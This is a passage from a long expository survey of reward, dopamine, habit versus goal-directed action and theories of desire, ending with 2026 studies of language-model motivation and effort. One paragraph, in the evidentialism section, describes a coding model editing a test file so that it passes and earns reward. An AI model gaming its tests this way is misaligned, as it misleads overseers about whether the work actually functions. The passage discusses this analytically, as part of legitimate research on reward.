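*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) tested the two theories in mice. After the mice had learned that a cue predicts a reward, the researchers added extra rewards, without warning for some mice and after a second cue for others. In both groups, the first cue now came before a smaller share of all rewards, so a theory that looks back from rewards to earlier cues predicts a weaker response to it in both. But licking and the dopamine response to the first cue fell only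 when the extra rewards came without warning. TD learning can explain this, given a suitable representation of the time between trials. Unannounced rewards raise the reward a mouse expects while waiting, so the cue raises that expectation by less.

In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, supporters of the causal theory reply that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. Every reward in the second group still followed a cue, so this would protect the original association. Their theory also predicts the finding that animals learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, roughly in proportion to the time between them. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate would learn the same amount from each reward however long the gap.

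Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the TD account substantially or to abandon it. Costa led the experiment with neutral cues, so this judgment is not impartial, but both researchers still count the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The resemblance is clearest in neurons that run from the midbrain's ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, and many other dopamine neurons behave differently. Some findings that don't fit the theory require only small changes to it. For example, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and TD learning can reproduce this if value climbs steeply enough near the goal. The results with neutral cues require a larger change, because the errors there seem to be about which event comes next.

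Even on the original account, dopamine corresponds to $\delta$, not $r$. It resembles the advantage in language-model training, which is the score minus the expected score. A monkey still drinks juice it fully expects, though its dopamine neurons no longer respond to the juice. Calculating $\delta$ also requires $r$, and Schultz and colleagues assume that information about reward reaches the dopamine neurons from elsewhere in the brain.

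### Rewards that evolved

In a video game, the program awards points. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that nothing in nature does this. An apple has a taste, but the animal's own brain has to treat that taste as good. They call this the reward paradox.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, suggest that evolution chose the reward function. They draw the boundary of the learner inside the animal, so that the systems producing its reward signals belong to the learner's environment. They then define the best reward function for a given kind of learner as

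$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where $E$ is an environment the animal might be born into, $h$ is the history of its life there if it learns from $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. The animal learns from $r$ and never receives $F$.

Their first experiment used the Hungry Thirsty grid world, which Booth and colleagues later gave to RL experts. Fitness here is the number of steps on which an agent isn't hungry, so water matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on lives of 75,000 steps, with food and water in different corners from one life to the next. The best one was:

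| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

So a hungry agent is slightly better off when it isn't thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger included a penalty for thirst, ideally about 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents drank so much that they didn't eat enough.

A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly, although it matches the fitness function exactly. Singh and colleagues think this is because it contains no negative rewards. The agents' estimates start near zero, so a small penalty makes what they have tried look worse than what they haven't, and they explore more.

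In the second experiment, two boxes held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it just after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty than usual when a box was half-open. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared.

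The reward function in these experiments captures what is the same in every life, such as the usefulness of water, while each agent learns a value function that captures what differs, such as the location of the water. But the researchers chose in advance which features a reward could depend on, then tried every candidate. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer to natural selection by letting simulated agents reproduce and die. Rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. Natural selection may therefore leave some of an animal's rewards poorly tuned.

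### Reward as a return to balance

A fixed reward for food would be a poor guide for an animal that has just eaten. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the state of the body. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, start from a set point $h^*$, the ideal level of some quantity such as energy or salt. The drive $D$ grows with the distance from the set point, and the reward for an outcome $K$ is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

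$$r = D(h) - D(h + K)$$

In the simplest case, the drive is the distance $|h^* - h|$ between the set point $h^*$ and the animal's level $h$. Suppose the set point is 100 and the animal's level is 60. Food that raises the level by 20 reduces the distance from 40 to 20, so the reward is +20. At a level of 100, the same food takes the animal 20 past its set point, and the reward is −20. If the drive is instead the square of the distance, the first portion gives a reward of $1600 - 400 = 1200$ and a second gives only 400, so the same food gives a hungrier animal more reward.

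An animal tastes food well before the food changes its body, so in the model it calculates the reward from an estimate of $K$ based on taste, and corrects this estimate as it finds out what the food does. Rats short of sodium drink salt solutions that they would normally avoid, and their dopamine response to the taste changes too. They drink lithium salt as readily as sodium salt, since the two taste alike to them, but not potassium salt.

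When real rats can choose between sodium and potassium, potassium makes up about a tenth of what they drink. Duriez and colleagues adjusted simulated rats to match this. The simulated rats' prediction errors then changed with their need for salt, much as dopamine does. The simulated rats also drank sodium and lithium about equally, but this only weakly supports the theory, because the researchers had given both salts the same starting estimate.

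Need can't be the whole story. Juechems and Summerfield mention that animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and that they drink saccharin, which has no nutritional value. An estimate based on taste could explain the first few sips of saccharin, but it ought to fall as the animal learns that nothing follows. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals do some things only because they like them. (The next section separates "liking" something from "wanting" it.)

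### The puzzle of reward

In standard reinforcement learning, the same number serves as the agent's teaching signal and defines what it should maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in animals does both. The puzzle of reward is that a teaching signal has to be simple enough for an animal to be born with it, but people try to achieve things that no inborn signal could detect, such as proving a theorem.

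Rats will press a bar that sends current through an electrode in their brains, and Schultz and colleagues report that the rats often choose this over food and sex. Pathways connected with dopamine neurons are among the most effective places for the electrode.

*Nativism* identifies reward with inborn signals triggered by things like rich food, sex and injury. A \$20 note acquires value because it predicts these signals. This view fits TD learning well, and it also fits the bar-pressing rats. However, if an animal aims at the signal itself, those rats have found the best possible life, and a person with a button that triggers the signal should press it forever. Science and love would be worth pursuing only for the signals they bring. De Font-Reaulx objects that we regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can resist it when we think about it.

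A nativist might answer that someone who puts down the phone expects better signals later, but this doesn't address the case of a button that works perfectly and has no side effects. The nativist could also say that the signal only causes learning. This is close to Turner's view of trained networks, and it makes the rats' behavior easy to understand, since stimulation strengthens whatever they did just before. But it doesn't settle what animals aim at.

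The *goal-based view*, which de Font-Reaulx attributes to Juechems and Summerfield, starts from the aims and treats reward as progress towards them. It extends the idea of a set point from hunger and thirst to things like money and status. A student who decides to become a lawyer picks that goal without comparing every possible future, and studying is then rewarding because it brings her closer to it. Similarly, some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful.

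On this view, a parent who wants their children to flourish has no reason to press the button, because it does nothing for the children. The difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. If people learn new goals, something has to teach them which to adopt, and progress towards goals they don't yet have can't do that. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs may lead to more complex goals, and that friends and advertising matter, but they admit that they don't know. The inborn signals that nativists describe would be an obvious starting point for an explanation.

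De Font-Reaulx's own answer, *evidentialism*, is that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, a hidden quantity that the mind tries to estimate and pursue. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses the image on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, and the estimate is about the object rather than the image.

For example, suppose an animal gives a new berry a 50% chance of being good. Good berries taste sweet 90% of the time and other berries 30% of the time. If this one tastes sweet, the chance that it is good rises to $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)$, or 75%. But if the animal knows that an electrode is producing the sweet taste, the chance stays at 50%, because the taste would occur whether or not the berry was good. An animal that reasoned like this would gain nothing by pressing the button, because it would only create misleading evidence for itself.

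Evidentialism also explains how information can change a desire without any new reward, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Evidentialism doesn't require a different learning rule. De Font-Reaulx notes that in simple settings TD learning still arrives at the right values if the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically wrong, for instance if the signal responds to sugar but basic value is healthy eating.

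The rats are only a mild problem for this view, because they don't know about the electrode. Drug users are a harder case, since they usually know where the feeling comes from and may crave the drug anyway. TD learning suggests one reason. Cocaine prolongs the effect of dopamine, so it may act on the prediction error. In the example with the juice, the error shrank as the animal learned, and the light's value approached 1. If a drug kept the error at 1 however well the animal predicted it, the value would go 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on without limit. Dudhabhate and Costa list a theory of addiction along these lines, though they say it is much disputed. If the theory is right, at least part of the brain learns from the signal whatever the signal's source, and evidentialism describes how a more reflective part can overrule it.

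It is also unclear what would make an estimate of basic value correct. An estimate of how far away an object is can match the real distance, but de Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and says that someone could pursue holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. This makes it hard to say why the electrode's signal is misleading and the taste of a good berry is not. Lorell, who defends a similar idea in an online discussion, says that learning about a hardwired aversion to ants in one's mouth partly explains away the bad feeling, as learning about a sprinkler partly explains a wet pavement. But the pleasant taste of sugar is hardwired too, and few people think this is a reason to discount it. In a summary of his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has tuned our minds to interpret these signals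 in ways that steer us towards what is good for us. The estimates could then be right or wrong about what is good for us, but this requires an independent account of what that is.

De Font-Reaulx thinks the same reasoning applies to AI. A coding model that treated passing tests as evidence of a working program would have no reason to edit the test file, because passing an edited test wouldn't show that the program works. Ordinary RL doesn't ensure that a model treats its tests this way. If an edited test earns a reward of 1, the update makes the edit more likely, just as the current from the electrode makes the rat more likely to press the bar.

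## How do biologists tell goal-directed action from habit?

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or only because food has followed pressing in that cage before. Both kinds of rat behave alike as long as pressing still produces food. Biologists tell them apart by changing what the rat wants and watching what it does, and researchers could try a similar test on a trained model.

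### Purpose as correction

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave a minimal definition of purpose. A purposeful system tends towards a final state and uses its remaining distance from that state to correct its behaviour. A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because it isn't heading for any final state.

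Bacteria meet it too. E. coli swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of a chemical such as sugar with the level a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres closer and 20 back, so it gains 10. Biologists call this movement chemotaxis.

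By the same standard, gradient descent has a purpose, since it repeatedly measures an error and reduces it. The image classifier it produces does not have one, because nothing corrects its labels once training ends.

Psychologists require more than course correction before they say a system has a goal, because a system can correct its course very well regardless of what it gains. In the 1960s, for example, the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutant bacteria that couldn't use the sugar galactose still swam towards it.

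### Knowledge and value

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed two criteria for a goal-directed action. The animal must act because it knows that the action leads to a particular outcome (the knowledge criterion) and because it values that outcome now (the value criterion). A habit meets neither criterion, since it is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded in that situation in the past.

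Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the standard way to tell the two apart, the outcome-devaluation test:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and gets an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them. A control rat gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, and goes on liking the pellets.
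3. Both rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the researchers count their presses.

If the first rat presses less than the control rat, it has combined two facts it learned separately: the lever gives pellets, and pellets are now disgusting. If it presses just as much, its pressing is a habit, even though it would refuse a pellet if offered one. Researchers can also devalue the food by letting the rat eat its fill of it just before the test.

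The lever delivers nothing in the test because even a habit would weaken if a disgusting pellet followed each press. The researchers then couldn't tell whether the rat had already known that pressing the lever produced the pellets.

### Two days of practice or seven

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran this test on mice whose heads they held still. Holding the heads still will let later studies follow the same brain cells for days under a microscope. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. At first every press earned a drink, but later a press worked only after an unpredictable wait, which averaged 30 seconds in the last stage of training. One group spent two days on that last stage and the other seven.

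Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of one flavour for 45 minutes. On one test day, this was the flavour it had worked for. On another, it was the other flavour, which filled the mouse up without putting it off the one it had worked for. The mouse then had 10 minutes with a lever that did nothing.

Among 27 mice, those with two days of practice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than they did on the other test day. Those with seven days of practice pressed about as much on both days. Because mice press at different rates, the researchers divided each mouse's presses on the day it had filled up on that flavour by its total for both days. A mouse that pressed 20 times on that day and 60 times on the other would score 0.25, and a mouse with a pure habit would score about 0.5. The mice with more practice scored significantly higher.

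The researchers also reversed the effect of pressing. Drinks now came every 20 seconds without any pressing, but each press restarted the wait, so a mouse that pressed every 15 seconds would get nothing. The mice with seven days of practice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. This result bears on the knowledge criterion because the drink was still as good and only the effect of the lever had changed.

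In an experiment with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues temporarily suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habits. Mice with seven days of practice again pressed less for the flavour they had just filled up on, while similar mice with a working striatum did not. The well-practised mice must still have known what the lever was for, even though this knowledge no longer affected what they did.

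Biologists can't tell from the number of rewards alone whether an action has become a habit. In one of the experiments Bouton reviews, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was playing. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough for a habit when the lever works throughout a session. This was because only about half the tones had brought a pellet. When every tone brought at least one, the rats formed a habit, even with the number of rewarded presses held equal. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. A new place or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again.

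### Stored values and predicted outcomes

RL can describe both kinds of control. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain that a model-free learner stores a running estimate of how good each action has been, but not what the action led to. A model-based learner stores what leads to what and works out an action's value when it has to choose.

Suppose pressing a lever gives a pellet worth 1 and pulling a chain gives sugar water worth 0.8. After enough practice, a model-free agent has stored the values 1 and 0.8, so it presses the lever. A model-based agent calculates

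$$\text{value}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is what that outcome is worth now. It also gets 1 and 0.8, and presses the lever.

Now the pellet becomes worthless. The model-based agent sets $u(\text{pellet})$ to 0, gets 0 for the lever and 0.8 for the chain, and pulls the chain at once. The model-free agent still has a stored value of 1 for the lever, so it presses, and it can lower that value only by pressing again. With a learning rate of 0.1, three presses that bring nothing of value lower it to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and the agent then tries the chain.

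The same numbers show why the test has to run without food. Suppose the model-based agent revises its predictions about the lever at the same rate of 0.1. The table shows how many times each agent presses the lever before first trying the chain.

| Agent | Pellet's worth | Test without food | Test with food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 1 | 3 | Never tries the chain |
| Model-free | 0 | 3 | 3 |
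| Model-based | 1 | 3 | Never tries the chain |
| Model-based | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the test without food, devaluing the pellet changes the model-based agent's first choice but doesn't affect the model-free agent. In the test with food, devaluation changes the behaviour of both, so a researcher who counted presses over a whole session could mistake the model-free agent for a goal-directed one.

Dayan and Berridge think there is good reason for a brain to have both systems. An animal can learn a model of the world quickly, but using it to work out long chains of consequences takes a lot of computation. Stored values need more experience to become accurate, but the animal can act on them without working out the consequences first. A brain that relied on whichever system was more certain would use the model early in training and stored values later, which fits what the mice did.

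Some possibilities lie in between. *Reward Bases* (2024) proposes that an animal stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by its current needs. The lever would have a food value of 1 and a sugar value of 0. When the animal has had enough food, the weight on food falls to zero, and so does the lever's value. The animal can therefore respond to devaluation at once, without planning or predicting what will happen next. It must still have learned which type of reward the lever brings, so it meets the knowledge criterion in a very simple way.

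### What would a machine do?

Most policy networks would keep pressing the lever until someone retrained them. A network could learn to switch if its training included many episodes with worthless pellets and its input showed when they were worthless. But it might have learned only which action to take when that signal appears. A fair test therefore needs a change that did not occur in the system's training.

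Planning isn't enough either. MuZero searches through possible futures, but its network predicts the reward for each action and needn't represent the pellet separately. If pellets lost their value, it would still predict a reward of 1 for pressing the lever until it had trained on new experience. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* comes closer, because it predicts outcomes and scores them in separate steps. However, a person changes which outcome scores well by supplying a new picture of the desired result, whereas the rat's own sickness changes what the pellet is worth to it.

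Testing a language model this way takes more care. A capable model would probably choose the chain if told in the prompt that pellets are now worthless. But a prompt has the same weakness here as in the tests for reward-seeking, and the model might also take the statement as a hint about what the user wants it to do.

A better test would copy the steps of the rat experiment. Suppose developers invent two commands, one that returns a map and one that returns a timetable. Either helps a model plan deliveries, but the map works slightly better, so RL teaches the model to ask for the map. The developers then train one copy of the model on documents that report serious errors in the maps, and another copy on documents that report the same errors in the timetables. The documents must not mention the commands, or a copy could learn directly which one to avoid. In the test, each copy chooses a command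 and gets no map, timetable or score.

If the first copy requests the timetable and the second still requests the map, the model has combined what it had learned about the commands with what it later learned about their results. If both request the map, the developers would have to check that the first copy had learned the bad news, just as researchers check that a rat refuses the pellets. They could also repeat the test at several points in training to see whether the choice becomes a habit.

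The reward-seeking study by Højmark and colleagues closely resembles this test, since it also used documents to change a model's beliefs and gave no new rewards. But its documents changed the model's beliefs about what would earn approval, not about how much approval was worth, so the study is more relevant to the knowledge criterion than to the value criterion. Even a clear pass on the map test would not show whether the model had used its own values or the user's. It might avoid a faulty map only because the user needs a good one.

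### "Wanting", "liking" and ordinary desire

The devaluation test assumes that an animal pursues an outcome to the extent that it values it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks this treats several different things as one. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he uses "liking" for the brain's immediate pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting" for a pull towards a reward or towards cues that predict it. He puts both words in quotation marks because both reactions can occur without any conscious feeling. Ordinary desire is different from both, and depends on remembering that a goal was good or expecting that it will be.

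Berridge and colleagues found that drugs that block dopamine did not weaken rats' reactions to sweet tastes. This was evidence against the view, held by most neuroscientists in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure. They judged the reactions by watching the rats' faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at a sweet taste, and gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. Human babies react in similar ways.

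Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe an experiment in which researchers destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum. The rats never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they reacted normally when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could even learn to dislike the sweet taste, which suggests that at least some learning about value doesn't need this dopamine, whatever part it plays as a prediction error signal. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats ate much more but showed no more signs of pleasure.

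Results in people mostly agree. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want cocaine or food, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of milkshakes. When doctors treat them with drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, 15% or more develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying them more than before.

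"Wanting" also comes and goes in a way that ordinary desire usually doesn't. When researchers used amphetamine to raise rats' dopamine for an hour, the rats' effort to get sugar rose sharply when a cue for sugar appeared. It fell back within about a minute after the cue had gone, while their dopamine was still raised.

Robinson and Berridge use this to explain addiction. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive for months or years, so cues for the drug set off ever stronger "wanting" even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. A person may then feel a powerful urge to take a drug they no longer enjoy and sincerely wish to give up. This doesn't happen to everyone, since only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Habit is a rival explanation, but it can't account for the new plans people often have to make to get hold of a drug, because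 a habit is a fixed response to a familiar situation.

The clearest example of behavior without a matching conscious desire comes from a study in which cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both were placebos and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge call this "wanting" without conscious desire. The explanation may be simpler, because cocaine could have strengthened whatever press came just before it, as current from an electrode does in rats.

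### A sudden taste for salt

The salt experiment is better evidence that an animal's attraction to a cue can become independent of everything it has learned about the cue's value. Robinson and Berridge (2013) report it in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (this is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the addiction theory). A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats didn't have to do anything to get either liquid.

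The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave them injections that produced a strong need for salt overnight. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state.

The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it came out, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. They tasted the salt water again only afterwards, and now showed signs of pleasure. Several days later, when their bodies were no longer short of salt, they were much less attracted to the lever.

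A stored value can't explain this change. If each squirt was worth −1, the lever's stored value would be close to −1 after 50 pairings, and it would stay there until the rat tasted salt in its new state and found it good. Homeostatic reward would make the salt rewarding once the rat tasted it, but the change came before that. The rat's memories of how good salt was can't explain the change either, because they were all of something disgusting.

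Dayan and Berridge conclude that the lever must have reminded the rat of the taste of salt itself, and that the rat's brain then valued this taste according to how much the rat needed salt at the time. They count this as a form of model-based evaluation because it depends on knowing which outcome the lever predicts.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such changes. In the simplest case, where nothing else follows the salt, the pull of the cue is

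$$\tilde V = r + \ln \kappa$$

where $r$ is the value learned in the past and $\kappa$ depends on the state of the body. In the state the rat trained in, $\kappa$ is 1 and the pull is just $r$, or −1. If the need for salt raises $\kappa$ to about 7.4, its logarithm is 2 and the pull becomes +1. For ordinary changes in appetite, they multiply $r$ by $\kappa$ instead, but multiplying by a positive number can't turn a repulsive cue into an attractive one. Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the rat's preferences among different solutions. If three of them were worth −0.5, −1 and −1.5, the worst would become the best. Adding 2 gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which keeps the order.

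The formula describes the change more than it explains it. Each appetite has its own $\kappa$, and the brain can apply the right $\kappa$ only if it already knows that this lever is paired with salt.

Brain recordings support the main finding. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, a sound rather than a lever predicted the salt water. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the dopamine system, at first fired strongly only at a different sound, which predicted sugar. Once the rats needed salt, the neurons fired about as strongly at the sound for salt, again before the rats had tasted any. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found a similar change in the other direction. When rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food immediately triggered less dopamine release, before the rats had experienced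 the cue and the food together again.

The rats' approach to the lever still should not be called goal-directed. They responded to the present value of salt, but nibbling the lever had never produced any, so their behaviour meets the value criterion but not the knowledge criterion. Robinson and Berridge point out that when rats have to choose an action to obtain salt, those in a new state of need have often failed to choose it until they could taste salt again.

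### Do we want things because we like them?

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that "wanting" and "liking" are as separate as Berridge believes. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that genes make certain things rewarding, such as a sweet taste, and that this explains both why an animal works for them and why it enjoys them. If a cue gives a 50% chance of juice worth 1, the animal's motivation before the result is 0.5, and its emotional state afterwards reflects a value of 1 or 0. On this view, wanting and liking reflect the same reward value, expected before the result and received after it. In people, how pleasant a food tastes at a given moment also predicts quite well whether they will keep eating it.

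Rolls criticises the evidence on two grounds. First, facial reactions to taste still occur in animals with only a brainstem left to control their behaviour, so they may be a poor measure of how much an animal values food. Second, an animal may keep working out of habit for a reward it no longer likes, and researchers may mistake this for "wanting".

The point about faces is a fair warning, but the rest of the brain may still influence these reactions in a healthy animal. Berridge reports that injecting certain drugs into small areas well above the brainstem doubles or triples the reactions to sweetness. Also, the studies of people on dopamine-blocking drugs relied on what they said, not on their faces.

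Habit is a plausible alternative explanation for some of the evidence on addiction, but it can't explain the salt experiment. The rats had practised moving away from the salt lever, yet they approached it the first time they saw it in their new state.

Rolls claims only that we *normally* want things because we like them, and Berridge agrees that the two usually go together. They disagree more about words, because Rolls objects to using terms for feelings when researchers have measured only a reflex or a learned approach to a cue. Berridge puts these terms in quotation marks to show that he doesn't necessarily mean conscious feelings, but readers can easily forget this. When a rat nibbles a metal lever, we can tell that it is strongly attracted to the lever, but not whether it feels any desire.

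## What would it take for a machine to want something?

Someone who wants tea will usually make some, enjoy the thought of it, consider it a good idea and keep thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses this example to sort theories of desire by which of these effects they treat as essential. A machine might show one effect without the others, so whether it wants something could depend on the theory. Three machines make useful test cases: an image classifier trained on labels, a game-playing agent still learning from its score, and a language model whose parameters no longer change.

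Most of these theories don't cover conscious feeling. Even if a machine wants something in their sense, whether it feels anything is still an open question, as it was for the rats that nibbled the salt lever.

### Enjoying something or thinking it good

The main exception is the pleasure-based theory, which holds that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. The philosopher Galen Strawson supports this theory by imagining creatures that can feel but could never act. Such creatures would still seem to want whatever pleased them.

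By this standard, nobody has shown that any of the three machines wants anything. The game agent's reward is a number that changes its parameters, and calling that number pleasure would need a separate argument. A language model may write that it would love to help, but it learned to write from people who say such things. Another supporter of the theory, Carolyn Morillo, identified pleasure with the release of dopamine, which would make an artificial prediction error a more plausible candidate for pleasure. But the rats that lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum still reacted normally to sweet tastes, which counts against her view. A more general objection to the theory is that people are often pleased because they got what they wanted, which suggests that the wanting came first.

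According to the good-based theory, wanting something means believing that it is good, or having it appear good to you. David Lewis argued against the belief version by showing that, within standard decision theory, desires can't always match beliefs about what is good, because new evidence changes the two in different ways. Animals pose a simpler problem, since a rat wants to get away from a cat but probably doesn't represent anything as good.

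The classifier doesn't represent anything as good either. The game agent estimates the return from each action, but an estimate of future points is not obviously a view about what is good. The language model looks like the best candidate of the three, since it can say which of two outcomes is better and give reasons. But it could have learned what people consider good without being drawn to any of it, and one would have to look at what it does to find out.

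### Trying to get it

The most widely held theory defines desire by action. In its simplest form, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this implies a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Philosophers such as Michael Smith therefore add a condition about belief. Someone who wants a mango is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to get them one, such as opening the fridge, going to the shop or asking a friend.

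In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) describes Warren Quinn's well-known objection to the action-based theory. Quinn imagines a man, "Radioman", who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The theory implies that he wants the radios on, but most people would say he just has an odd compulsion.

The classifier's labels are more like the stutter than the search for a mango. The classifier has one way of responding to a picture of a panda, and it has no beliefs about what its answer will cause. The game agent is harder to judge. A model-free agent has no model of what its actions lead to, but a model-based one is closer to the search for a mango, because it can switch to another route when its predictions change. A language model can also find new routes, and a coding model that can't install one library will often try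 another. But it usually does this because somebody gave it a task, which leaves open whether it has any aims of its own that it would work for.

### What models say they prefer and what they work for

Several experiments from 2026 looked for such aims by asking models what they prefer or by watching what they choose.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale up to 100. The models gave similar ratings when asked twice (the average correlation was 0.88). They rated tasks like explaining code high and tasks like counting from 1 to 1 billion low.

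In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. The models tended to choose the task they had said they were more motivated to do. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had scored 12 points higher on average. When it switched between the two, their ratings didn't differ significantly. However, the researchers stopped each model as soon as it had named a task, so the choices, like the ratings, were only statements.

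When the models carried out the tasks, their motivation ratings correlated moderately (0.33 to 0.41) with another model's scores for the quality of the work. This may have little to do with motivation, because the set included tasks that a language model can't do or has learned to refuse. A low rating for one of these might just be an accurate forecast of a poor result. Other ratings, such as high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, seem to come from what people write about themselves.

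Nahum and colleagues also found that a sentence at the start of the prompt could change both ratings and choices. Models chose a task more often when offered \$1,000 for it, and strongly avoided tasks described as futile. Calling a task meaningless lowered the quality and length of the work in every model, while encouragement had mixed effects. The researchers conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation. But their futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", and a model that follows instructions could treat this as permission to do less.

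Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a stricter test that kept the task the same and changed only what would happen if the model did it well. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people of one nationality or another. Other pairs concerned religions, animals and government policies. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each outcome. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices they had held back, so the models' preferences were quite consistent.

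They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

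If the models wanted the outcomes they preferred, they should have produced better work to get them. The researchers ran three further comparisons to check that the models could do better work at all.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
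| "You are a world-class" essayist or translator | "You are a skilled" essayist or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The result for the models' own preferences is close to chance, with a margin of error from 48.7% to 53.6%. A small effect is possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives led to no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

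The models may not have believed in the sponsor, just as a person might not believe that a good translation would save a thousand strangers. The models did worse work when the same kind of competition would fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the researchers had picked harmful outcomes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to the words rather than trying to prevent the outcomes. Models may also have learned to work to a similar standard whatever the work is for, as many professionals do.

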